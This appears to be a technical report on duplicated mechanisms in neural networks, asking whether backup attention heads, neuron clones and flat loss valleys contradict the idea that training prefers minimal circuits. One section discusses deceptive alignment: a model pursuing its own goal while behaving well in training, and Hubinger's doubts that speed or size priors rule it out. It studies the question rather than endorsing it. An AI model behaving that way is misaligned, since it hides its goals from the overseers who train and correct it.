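# Redundancy, flat minima and parameter degeneracy as a challenge to minimal-circuit priors

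## Background: duplicated mechanisms and the idea that training prefers simple solutions

Trained neural networks often contain more than one set of parts that can do the same job. When a researcher switches off the part of a language model that seems to produce some behaviour, the behaviour can continue almost unchanged because another part produces it too. According to many accounts of why deep learning works, training favours simple solutions, and some of these accounts measure simplicity by counting working parts. If training favoured the fewest parts, the spare ones would be hard to explain. Whether both claims can be true depends on what "simple" means and what training favours.

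In this report, a *mechanism* is a set of parts inside a network that carry out one identifiable computation. A *copy* is a second mechanism that does the same job on the inputs being considered, even if it works differently inside. Saying that training "prefers" one solution to another means only that training ends at the first more often.

### Parameters, loss and the loss landscape

A neural network is a function that computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random parameter values and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, finds the direction in which a small change to the parameters would lower the loss fastest, then takes a small step in that direction. In practice, each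 step estimates this direction from a random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Each possible setting of a model's parameters is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The loss landscape is the surface whose height above each point is the loss at that setting, and training moves the parameters downhill on it.

Two parameters are few enough to draw. Take a network that multiplies its input $x$ first by $a$ and then by $b$, and suppose that the right output is always $x$ itself. If the inputs are all 1 or −1 and the loss is the squared error, then

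$$L(a,b) = (ab-1)^2.$$

At the point $(2, 1)$ the network doubles its input and the loss is 1. The slope there is 2 in the direction of $a$ and 4 in the direction of $b$, so a downhill step of a tenth of the slope leads to $(1.8, 0.6)$, where the product is 1.08 and the loss is 0.0064. A few more steps bring the loss very close to zero. The loss reaches its minimum of zero everywhere on the curve $ab = 1$, which includes $(1, 1)$, $(2, 0.5)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, and the network computes the same function at all of these points. Gradient descent from $(1, 2)$ ends at a different point on the curve than gradient descent from $(2, 1)$.

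Real networks have the same feature on a much larger scale. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from language models in which two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so a great many pairs of matrices produce the same output. Several later arguments depend on how gently the loss rises as one leaves such a valley floor (flatness) and on the number of directions along which the loss stays level or nearly so (degeneracy).

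### Transformers

Much of the evidence about duplicated mechanisms comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back.

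A layer normally has two stages. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, takes a weighted sum of what the stream holds at those tokens, transforms the sum and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The second stage is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units that works on each token separately. GPT-2 small, a much-studied older model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the scores into probabilities.

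*From Concepts to Components* (2025) puts the whole arrangement in one line. If $r_l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a_{l,h}$ the contribution of head $h$ and $m_l$ that of the MLP, then

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_h a_{l,h} + m_l.$$

Attention heads in the same layer add their outputs to the residual stream, and later layers receive only the sum. Two heads that each add half of a vector therefore have the same effect on later layers as one head that adds the whole vector.

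### Circuits and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a network do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one way of thinking about networks, which is that "they learn parameters that implement neural algorithms", with different parts responsible for different steps. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made this concrete by treating GPT-2 small as a graph, with heads and other components as nodes and their interactions as edges. It defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses essentially the same definition. From here on, "circuit" and "mechanism" mean the same thing.

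Wang and colleagues studied how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that produces most of this behaviour. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

They traced the circuit mainly by path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different sentence, but only along chosen paths through the network. They tested the circuit by ablation, switching off part of the network to see what depends on it. The crudest method sets a head's output to zero, but later parts may rely on the head's average output, and a zero can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation replaces the output with the head's average over a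 reference set of inputs, which removes only the information that varies across that set. Resampling ablation uses the head's output on a different input, which keeps the network in familiar states but requires suitable pairs of inputs.

If performance collapses after an ablation, the rest of the network could not compensate for the missing part. If performance holds, the part may have done nothing, or it may have done a job that another part can also do. Wang and colleagues illustrate this ambiguity with a toy model in which two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, run in parallel and an OR operation combines their results. The model still works when either circuit is removed, so a researcher who tests one at a time would conclude that neither matters. A researcher who tests whether $C_1$ alone reproduces the model's behaviour would find that it does, and would miss $C_2$. To detect such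 omissions, Wang and colleagues propose a completeness test, which makes the same ablations in the proposed circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still agree. If the proposed circuit contains only $C_1$, removing $C_1$ from both leaves the proposed circuit empty while the full model still works through $C_2$, so the two disagree.

The toy example has counterparts in real models. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports something similar for the heads that continue repeated sequences.

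### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A network with many more parameters than it needs can fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies functions that take seven bits and return one, which are small enough to count. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so each function is a list of 128 zeros and ones. Training on 64 of the inputs leaves the outputs for the other 64 free, so $2^{64}$ functions, about twenty billion billion, fit the training set perfectly. On any unseen input, half of these functions return 0 and half return 1, so a learner that picked among them at random would do no better than a coin toss. Trained networks do far better when the target is simple, so they cannot be picking at random.

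Bayes' rule gives a vocabulary for this. For a function $f$ and a training set $S$,

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

The prior $P(f)$ is how strongly the learner favours $f$ before it has any data. Mingard and colleagues define it for a network as the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute $f$. The likelihood $P(S \mid f)$ is how probable the training data would be if $f$ were right. If we require a perfect fit, it is 1 for functions that match every example and 0 for the rest. The posterior $P(f \mid S)$ is how strongly the learner favours $f$ given the data. Functions that fit all have the same likelihood, and $P(S)$ is the same for every $f$, so any differences in their posteriors come from the prior. For example, if $f$ and $g$ both fit and $f$ has a thousand times the prior probability of $g$, it also has a thousand times the posterior probability.

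SGD does not draw parameters at random, so for a trained network, "prior" means the effective preference among solutions that fit equally well, whatever its cause. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that, to a first approximation, SGD finds functions as often as the Bayesian posterior predicts. They also changed the prior by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. In networks with one common type of unit, this weakened the preference for simple functions, meaning those represented by a list of 128 bits that compresses well. Networks with either distribution reached zero training error, but those with the wider one did markedly worse on new inputs when the target was simple.

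Such a preference is usually called an inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the idea to Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a learner with no bias beyond agreement with its examples can do no better than memorise them. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that deep networks are no exception. An inductive bias need not rule out any solutions. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) uses the term soft inductive bias for a preference among solutions that fit equally well. His example is a high-order polynomial whose training penalises the coefficient of $x^j$ more heavily as $j$ increases. If the data points lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through all of them, but the straight line has the smallest penalty, so training favours it.

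Wilson's polynomial lacks one complication that networks have. Two polynomials with different coefficients are different functions, so a preference among parameters is at once a preference among functions. In a network many settings share a function, as they did along the valley floor $ab = 1$. The prior of a function is then a total over all the settings that compute it. If one could sort those settings by the mechanism $m$ they use, it would read

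$$P(f) = \sum_m P(f, m).$$

A total can be large however it is divided among its terms. So even very good evidence that networks favour simple functions leaves open whether they compute those functions with one mechanism or several.

### The puzzle of the second head

Suppose a small transformer has learned to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and two of its heads, A and B, can each copy the correct name to the output. The two names are the only possible outputs. Each head adds 5 to the lead of the correct name's score over the other's, and a lead of $d$ gives the correct name a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$. That probability is 99.995% with both heads on ($d = 10$), 99.3% with only one on ($d = 5$), and 50% with both off ($d = 0$).

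The minimal-circuit prior is the hypothesis that, among solutions that fit the data, training favours the one with the fewest computing parts. Under this hypothesis, training should have kept one head and dropped the other. We need to compare this example with two networks that training might have produced instead. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right name.

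| Network | Head A adds | Head B adds | Lead of the right name | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary head | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| Two ordinary heads | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| One strong head | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.00005 |

Three questions hide in this example, and an answer to one of them is easily taken for an answer to another.

Training can prefer one function over another even when both fit the training data. Suppose every training sentence mentions the recipient first. The model could then fit the data perfectly by outputting either the name that occurs only once or the first name in the sentence. These rules give different answers on new sentences that mention the recipient later, so the preference between them determines how well the model generalises. Mingard and colleagues measured this kind of preference. The number of heads has little bearing on it, since one head or two could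 implement either rule.

The pair of ordinary heads and the single strong head produce the same output on every sentence, so no data could favour one over the other. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* reports the same freedom in small transformers whose task is known exactly, because the task constrains only the total contribution across heads. Copies are a puzzle for the minimal-circuit prior if it is read as a claim about which mechanism training prefers for a given function. On a weaker reading, training favours functions that *some* small circuit could compute, without necessarily using that circuit, and a second head is compatible with this.

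Adding a second copy to a single ordinary head cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005. Gradient descent can build the copy for that reason alone, in which case its presence is not evidence of a preference among equally good solutions. The copy may also help on text the researcher hasn't tested. Wang and colleagues thought it unlikely that SGD would select perfectly redundant modules, but more likely that heads would look redundant on a narrow slice of the training data. Two heads that match on sentences about Mary and John may differ on other text, where the model needs both. They also suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors having a spare. Ablation alone cannot show whether the copy helps reduce the loss, because it compares the trained network with a damaged version of itself rather than with the best network that training could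 have reached without the copy.

The rival answers to what training prefers are small circuits, short descriptions and robustness. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues for small circuits because minimising a certain measure of parameter size in a residual network yields a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for short descriptions because the smallest total weight that a certain kind of network needs to compute a function grows in proportion to the length of the shortest program for it, up to a logarithmic factor. The essay *Simple versus Short* argues that simplicity in the Bayesian sense also includes robustness, a preference for programs that still give the right answer when some of their symbols are misread. It leaves open whether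 neural network training shares that preference.

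## What circuit size, description length and running time each say about copies

"Simple" can mean having few parts, having a short description or taking little time, and a second copy adds a different amount of complexity in each sense. Computer scientists have an exact measure for each. Each measure applies first to a particular circuit or program, and the complexity of a function is the lowest value among all the circuits or programs that compute it.

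### Gates, bits and steps

Circuit size is a number of logic gates. Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, use a single kind of gate, NAND, which takes two bits and returns 0 only when both are 1. They wire the gates together without loops, from the input bits to one output bit, and write $|c|$ for the number of gates in circuit $c$, not counting the inputs. The complexity of a function $f$ is the size of its smallest circuit:

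$$I(f) = \min_{c \text{ computes } f} |c|.$$

To get a prior from this, they imagine drawing a circuit at random. Their version gives size $g$ a total probability of $2^{-(g+1)}$ and divides it equally among all circuits of that size. A function's prior probability is the total probability of the circuits that compute it.

Description length is a number of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$ in some fixed programming language. Ray Solomonoff built a prior in the same spirit in 1964, by imagining a universal computer that reads a series of coin flips as its program. A particular program of $l$ bits then comes up with probability $2^{-l}$, so

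$$P(f) = \sum_{p \text{ computes } f} 2^{-l(p)}.$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. By the coding theorem, $-\log_2 P(f)$ lies within a constant of $K(f)$, so the shortest program's weight is within a constant factor of the whole sum.

Minimum description length, a method for choosing among hypotheses, also counts the bits needed to state the data. In its two-part code, the first part states a function and the second part states the training set $S$ with the help of that function:

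$$C(f) = K(f) - \log_2 P(S \mid f).$$

A more complicated function is worth having if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first. Musat connects this to training with a theorem about looped networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly. When the task is complex enough, the best possible solution under a well-chosen penalty on weight size has a total $C(f)$ close, in relative terms, to the minimum.

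A program's running time can mean the largest number of steps it takes on any input or the average over some set of inputs. For a circuit, running time usually means depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, lists these variants in *Musings on the Speed Prior* and uses "speed prior" for any preference built on them. He also includes circuit size, although he remarks that a count of gates is a kind of description length.

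The measures can disagree widely. Wyeth and Sturtivant point out that a short program may have no small circuit, because a long run takes a great many gates to implement. An instruction to repeat a calculation a million times takes about 20 bits to state, but translating it literally into a circuit takes a million copies of the calculation.

### What a copy costs

A circuit with two identical copies of a 20-gate mechanism and an OR to combine their results, as in the toy model of Wang and colleagues, has 43 gates, because an OR takes three NAND gates. Under Wyeth and Sturtivant's prior, all circuits of size 43 together have $2^{23}$ (about eight million) times less probability than all circuits of size 20. The prior also divides that smaller probability among far more circuits. A gate that feeds into nothing adds as much to a circuit's size as one that works.

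A second copy lengthens a program only by an instruction to run the first part twice and combine the answers, which might take 10 bits however long the repeated part is. More copies add hardly any length, because stating a number $k$ takes about $\log_2 k$ bits. If the second mechanism does the same job by a different method, the program has to describe that method in full as well.

Running time depends on how the copies are arranged. Two copies take about twice as many steps as one if they run one after the other. If they run side by side, as two attention heads in the same layer do, the only added depth comes from the gates that combine them.

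An ordinary transformer has no equivalent of "do it twice". If head B duplicates head A, it cannot reuse A's weights, so training has to set every weight of the copy separately, and a code that lists the weights one by one has to list them all again. A good compression program could detect the repetition in the finished file, but training does not work on the compressed file. Musat's looped network is closer to a computer because, in his proof, the weights store the text of a program, which the network writes into its working memory and runs. A repeat instruction would therefore add little to the description length there too.

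| Measure | An identical second copy | A second mechanism that works differently |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | As many gates again, plus a few to combine | All the gates of the second mechanism, plus a few to combine |
| Program length | A short "do it twice" | Up to the full length of a second program |
| List of weights, none shared | All the weights again | All the weights of the second mechanism |
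| Steps, one after the other | About twice as many | The steps of both |
| Depth, side by side | Only the combining step | Only the combining step, unless the second mechanism is deeper |

The two-part code measures a copy's description length on the same scale as the training loss. In the name-copying example, a second ordinary head cut the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005, which saves about 0.0096 bits per sentence. A copy that adds 10 bits to the description therefore shortens the total code only after roughly 1,040 sentences. If the head has 200,000 weights of 8 bits each and the code must list them all, the copy needs about 166 million sentences to do so. One strong head gives the same saving and needs only some larger weights, so a learner that minimised such a code would almost always choose the strong head.

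### Why random programs contain so much surplus

So far we have compared individual circuits or programs. A prior over functions adds up the probability of all the circuits or programs that compute the same function, so one function can get much more probability than another even if no single program has an advantage.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, give a small example. Every program is a string of exactly $T$ bits, and all $2^T$ strings are equally likely. The computer reads a string until it meets an END marker and ignores the rest. If the shortest program for $f$ has $C$ bits, marker included, then the other $T - C$ bits are free, and $2^{T-C}$ strings start with that program. Hence

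$$P(f) \ge \frac{2^{T-C}}{2^T} = 2^{-C}.$$

This is Solomonoff's weighting, although the prior has no explicit penalty on length. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses the same fact about fixed-length programs and derives a similar bound for neural networks.

Suppose that $T = 100$ and that two functions fit the training data, one with a shortest program of 20 bits and the other with a shortest program of 40 bits. These programs account for at least $2^{80}$ strings for the first function and $2^{60}$ for the second. Counting only those strings, the simpler function's share is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as large.

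A typical program among the $2^{80}$ strings for the simpler function has 20 working bits and 80 bits of padding that the computer never reads. To run a second copy, the program needs the 10-bit instruction from before, which leaves 70 free bits and therefore $2^{70}$ strings, about one in a thousand. In a language without such an instruction, the program has to contain the 20 bits twice and perhaps 10 more to combine the results, which leaves $2^{50}$ strings, or one in a billion. The padding also contains the 20-bit program by accident in roughly one string out of 17,000, but the computer never runs that copy.

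Surplus can be active or inert. *Active surplus* takes part in the computation or can take it over, as a spare attention head does. *Inert surplus* can change without affecting the output. A prior of this kind predicts a lot of inert surplus and very few active copies.

The preference for simple functions depends on the padding. Buzaglo and colleagues consider a language in which every function has exactly one valid description. A learner that picks among these descriptions with equal probability favors no function. They also note that a learner looking for the single most probable string in the padded language would have no basis for choosing, because all the strings are equally probable.

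The length $C$ roughly determines the total probability $P(f) = \sum_m P(f,m)$, and the number of ways to write each mechanism $m$ determines how that total is divided among the mechanisms.

### Idle neurons in a wide network

Buzaglo and colleagues extend the count from programs to networks by using idle neurons in place of the END marker, which networks lack. They assume that the correct labels come from a narrow network, the teacher, and that the learner is a wider network, the student. Each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero. The student learns by guess and check, repeatedly drawing all its weights at random until a draw fits every training example. This is impractical for large networks, but it separates the effect of the prior from that of gradient descent.

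In the simplest case, the teacher has 5 hidden neurons, the student has 100, there are 10 inputs and each weight has $Q = 16$ possible values. The student computes the teacher's function if 5 of its neurons have the teacher's weights and the other 95 have an outgoing weight of zero. This fixes 150 of the student's 1,100 weights (50 incoming and 100 outgoing), and the other 950 can take any value. The probability $\tilde p$ that a random student matches the teacher is therefore at least $16^{-150}$.

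That is a tiny number, but only its logarithm matters. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that guess and check ends with an error below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if the number of training examples exceeds

$$\frac{-\ln \tilde p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 10% and a confidence of 95%, this comes to about 4,300 examples, compared with about 30,500 under the standard bound that counts all of the student's weights. The student's extra width does little harm because most of the extra weights are free to vary.

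If each neuron also has a scaling factor, setting that factor to zero switches the neuron off, and in wide, deep networks the guarantee improves further. Making neurons easier to switch off thus strengthens the preference for simple functions.

The proof counts only students with idle neurons, but the same numbers can also be used to compare idle neurons with active copies. An idle spare neuron has 10 free incoming weights, so it has $16^{10}$ possible settings. An exact copy of a working neuron must match all 10 of its incoming weights, and the two outgoing weights must add up to the teacher's value. At most 16 settings do that, so idle spares outnumber copies of a given neuron by about 70 billion to one. Random drawing therefore almost never creates a copy. But it doesn't tend to remove an existing copy, because once two neurons share their incoming weights, only one of those 16 or so settings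 leaves the second neuron idle.

The theorem assumes that a narrow teacher exists, which is hard to check on real data. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would guarantee at most 25% error on the ImageNet photo dataset if a teacher one twentieth as wide, with about 159,000 parameters, gave the right labels. They could not test whether such a teacher exists, partly because very narrow networks are hard to train. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) gives the same account of the mechanism, in which surplus parameters give simple functions a large share of the prior, so a random search needs relatively few trials to fit a simple target.

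### What Mingard and colleagues measured

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Nature Communications, 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues give the most direct evidence for a preference among functions. They drew a hundred million random parameter settings for a network with 10 layers of 40 units and recorded which seven-bit function each setting computed. They measured a function's complexity $K$ by how badly its list of 128 outputs compresses.

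The probability of a function with complexity $K$ fell roughly as $2^{-aK}$, so each simple function was much more probable than each complex one. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so their total probability scales roughly as $2^{(1-a)K}$. With $a = 1$, all levels of complexity have about the same total. With $a = 0.8$, the functions at complexity 100 would together have about a thousand times the probability of those at complexity 50.

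Widening the distribution of the initial weights moved a network from the first situation towards the second. With a standard deviation of 1, the total probability was nearly flat across complexity levels. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions still had about $10^{25}$ times the average probability of a function, but this bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions with complexity. In one experiment with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the network with a standard deviation of 1 never produced a solution with complexity above about 70, and the network with a standard deviation of 8 never produced one below about 70.

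Multiplying the measured prior by the likelihood also predicted fairly accurately how complex the solutions of trained networks would be, which is some evidence that the random draws are relevant to training. On the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with wider initial weights again did worse on new images. The functions there are too large for the full calculation, so the argument relies on their similarity to the small system.

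Because $K$ depends only on the outputs, a network with five copies of a mechanism has the same $K$ as a network with one.

These measurements also support a universal preference for short programs less than they appear to. *Solomonoff induction* argues that any predictor we can build corresponds to some computable measure of description length, so calling this prior a stand-in for Solomonoff's tells us little. Musat found that his theorem about the smallest possible weights does not extend to random weights in any simple way. When he drew the weights of ever larger looped networks independently, either almost none of the networks had small weights or almost none ever produced an output. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the classical theory proves a link between simplicity and generalisation only for whole classes of models, while the newer accounts rely on the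 simplicity of individual models and have no such proof. The guarantee of Buzaglo and colleagues avoids the most serious of these problems because it depends on the probability $\tilde p$ and not on a measure of simplicity, but it applies to guess and check.

### Functions that decompose in many ways

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has proposed another description of the functions that networks favour. His short note *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions* starts from the fact that a network with $l$ layers computes a composition $f = f_1 \circ f_2 \circ \dots \circ f_l$. If $N(f)$ is the number of parameter settings that compute $f$, and $N(f_i)$ the number of settings of layer $i$ that compute $f_i$, then

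$$N(f) = \sum_{f_1 \circ \dots \circ f_l = f} N(f_1)\,N(f_2)\cdots N(f_l).$$

A function that can be split into layers in many ways has many terms in its sum, so a random draw is more likely to produce it.

For example, suppose each layer takes one bit and returns one bit, so it can only copy the bit, flip it, always return 0 or always return 1, and each of these operations has one parameter setting. Two layers then have 16 settings, of which two copy the bit (copy then copy, flip then flip), two flip it, six always return 0 and six always return 1. With three layers, each constant function has 28 of the 64 settings and copying has 4. The constant functions have more settings because a single constant layer makes all the layers before it irrelevant, so those layers are again inert surplus.

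Each term in the proposal's sum is a different network, so the proposal does not imply that any one network is full of copies. If a function has a thousand decompositions, a random draw has a thousand ways to produce it, and the resulting network uses one of them. One would expect different training runs to find different mechanisms for the same function, even if each trained network contains only one. The formula also concerns successive layers, whereas the spare heads in language models often work in parallel.

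### Why the smallest solution matters in AI safety

AI safety researchers care about the difference between small and simple because of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has its own goal and behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so serves that goal. Its behaviour in training doesn't reveal the deception, so some researchers have turned to the prior. They conjectured that the smallest or fastest solution to a task is never deceptive unless the task itself requires deception. They argue that a deceptive model has to work out both how to do the task and that it should do it, while an honest model can skip the second step. A strong enough preference for small circuits or fast programs would then favour the honest model.

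Hubinger lays out this argument in *Musings on the Speed Prior* and gives three reasons to doubt it. First, a pure speed prior selects a huge lookup table, so any usable version must also favor short descriptions, and nobody knows which model that combination would favor. Second, a model with memory could work out its strategy once and store the result, so deception would take little computation. Third, a hard enough task may require the model to search for an algorithm while it is running, and the fastest search does not find the fastest algorithm. It finds one that is easy to reach, which probably means one with a short description, and Hubinger thinks such algorithms are quite likely to be deceptive. The smallest or fastest model could therefore be a quick search that ends in a deceptive algorithm. Hubinger concedes that a prior on short descriptions has a similar problem, because the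 simplest search need not be a search for simple algorithms.

Hubinger also doubts that fast solutions generalise. He imagines training a model to predict how balls bounce in a box, using data in which each ball only hits its neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of balls for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbours and fails once the balls mix. He thinks experiments on double descent also support his doubt. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data often peaks at about the size where it can just fit the training set, and then falls. Choosing the smallest network that fits would therefore mean choosing one near the peak. A commenter on the essay replied that these experiments don't test speed, because they vary a network's width but not its depth. The results are still a problem for a preference for small size.

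Copies matter because the conjecture is about minimal solutions. Even if the smallest circuit for every task were honest, we could infer little about a trained network that contains mechanisms it doesn't need. A spare name-copying head is harmless and may well have lowered the loss, but its presence would show that training does not reliably remove computation the task doesn't require. The conjecture depends on something removing that computation.

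### Can a network of fixed size prefer a small circuit?

Some critics reject the premise of this discussion because they think priors over program length, circuit size and speed cannot distinguish between the networks that training could produce. They point out that deep learning adjusts the parameters of one large arithmetic circuit, whose structure, size and running time stay the same throughout training, rather than searching through programs or circuits of varying length.

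The objection is largely right about running time. A head whose output has no effect takes as long to run as one that matters, so a single pass through the network cannot become faster during training, although a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can vary the number of passes. The padded programs are already a counterexample for description length, because they all had exactly $T$ bits and the prior still favoured functions with short programs.

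Circuit size allows a similar reply, since the number of parts that matter can vary while the total number of parts stays fixed. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studies a network with discrete weights that corresponds exactly to a logical formula, an OR of several AND terms. The smallest weights that compute a function correspond to its shortest formula. Weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every training step, therefore acts as a penalty on formula length. A duplicate term adds length without changing the function, so weight decay works against copies themselves in this network.

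Jacot's theorem about circuit size and residual networks has different consequences for copies, although it looks like the same result for more realistic networks. If his measure is small, one could prune nearly all of a network's connections and change the output very little, so a small circuit for the function exists. The network itself may still be large and full of duplicates.

The simpler of his two measures makes this easy to check. It multiplies the size of each parameter by the strength of that parameter's effect on the output and adds up the results:

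$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \, \lVert \partial_{\theta_i} f_\theta \rVert.$$

The earlier two-parameter network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. Changing $a$ affects the output with strength $|b|$, and changing $b$ affects it with strength $|a|$, so the measure equals $2|ab|$, which is 2 when $a = b = 1$. Two parallel paths, each with $a = 1$ and $b = \tfrac12$, add up to the same function. Each path contributes 1, so the total is still 2, although the number of working parameters has doubled from two to four. Two full-strength paths give a total of 4, the same as one path of double strength, so the measure does not distinguish two ordinary heads from one strong head.

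Jacot's proof needs a more complicated measure, which is not exactly additive in this way. But the example isolates the difference between his networks and Mingard's. With continuous weights, two copies can each run at half strength, and their total complexity is no higher than the original's. If every weight must be a whole multiple of some smallest step, a mechanism that already uses the smallest weights cannot be halved, so the second copy adds as much complexity as the first.

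## Kinds of redundancy and what trained networks show

Whether spare parts count against the minimal-circuit prior depends on how the network combines them. The name-copying example can illustrate five ways of doing so. Suppose the right name should lead the wrong one by 10. Let $a$ be 1 when head A finds the right name and 0 when a researcher has removed that head, and define $b$ and $c$ the same way for heads B and C.

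| Arrangement | Lead of the right name | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert part | $10a + 0 \cdot b$ | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Identical parts that add up | $5a + 5b$, same method | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Unlike parts that share the work | $5a + 5b$, different methods | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Backup | $10a + 10(1-a)b$ | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Vote | $10 \cdot \text{majority}(a,b,c)$ | 10 | 10 | 0 |

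The inert head B is inert surplus and not a copy. A minimal-circuit prior that counts only working parts can ignore it.

Identical parts are active copies, and one strong head could replace the pair. A prior that counts parts predicts that training will merge them.

Parts that work differently are redundant only on inputs where their methods give the same answer. For example, head A might look for the name that occurs once and head B for the name that comes first. If other text requires both methods, a minimal-circuit prior can account for the overlap as a side effect. Biologists call such overlap between different parts degeneracy. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman used the term in 1999, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes it from a 2001 paper by Edelman and Gally. This sense of the word is unrelated to degeneracy in a loss landscape.

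A backup for head A is active surplus even though it contributes nothing while head A works. It is the hardest case for the minimal-circuit prior because deleting it would change no outputs. Defenders of the prior would have to show that the backup has another function elsewhere.

In a vote, the extra heads are unnecessary if every head is always right. But if each head errs independently on 10% of sentences, a majority of three errs on only 2.8%. The vote then computes a more accurate function than any single head does, so it doesn't count against the prior. Averaging is the continuous version of a vote. The mean of $n$ estimates with independent noise of size $\sigma$ has noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

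### Averaging in wide image classifiers

Image classifiers provide good evidence for averaging. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the neurons in a trained network's last hidden layer, set the others to zero and measured the error without retraining. In a network that told odd handwritten digits from even ones, about 50 of the 512 neurons were enough to classify nearly the whole training set correctly. The CIFAR-10 network needed about 100 of 512 neurons to do the same, and the network for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, needed about 200 of 1,024. Doimo and colleagues call a group of neurons that can do this a clone. The layer in the digit network therefore had room for about ten clones, and the layers in the other two had room for about five each.

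Almost any sufficiently large random subset of neurons can serve as a clone, so a clone is not a fixed module. A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer's activity almost perfectly from that of one clone, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated from neuron to neuron. For subsets of $w$ neurons above the clone size, the gap between their test error and that of a large ensemble of networks shrank roughly as $w^{-1/2}$, as expected from averaging, so four times as many neurons cut the gap by about half.

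Widening these networks produced more clones, which fits poorly with a general preference for few parts. The clones appeared only in networks trained with weight decay, whereas in Mingard's network with discrete weights the same penalty worked against duplicates.

The clones may still have lowered the loss directly. One CIFAR-10 network reached zero training error at about epoch 160, and over the next 20 epochs the larger clones reached zero error on their own while the test error fell slightly. A classifier that makes no mistakes can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, so the later changes don't have to reflect a preference among equally good solutions.

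Clones also require spare capacity. On ImageNet, a network with 8,192 neurons in its last layer still misclassified about 8% of the training images and showed no clones. The closest result to exactly identical neurons is theoretical work on two-layer networks, cited by Doimo and colleagues. With unlimited training data, the optimal solutions for these networks contain hidden neurons that duplicate the key features.

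### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. After Wang and colleagues removed its three main name-copying heads, they identified the eight heads that now influenced the answer most and named them backup name movers. Although these heads can do the same job, only four of them closely resembled the main heads in the intact model. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

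In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the backup heads compensate when the main heads are removed. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When they removed the main heads again but held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the increase in the backups' output had been helping to maintain the lead.

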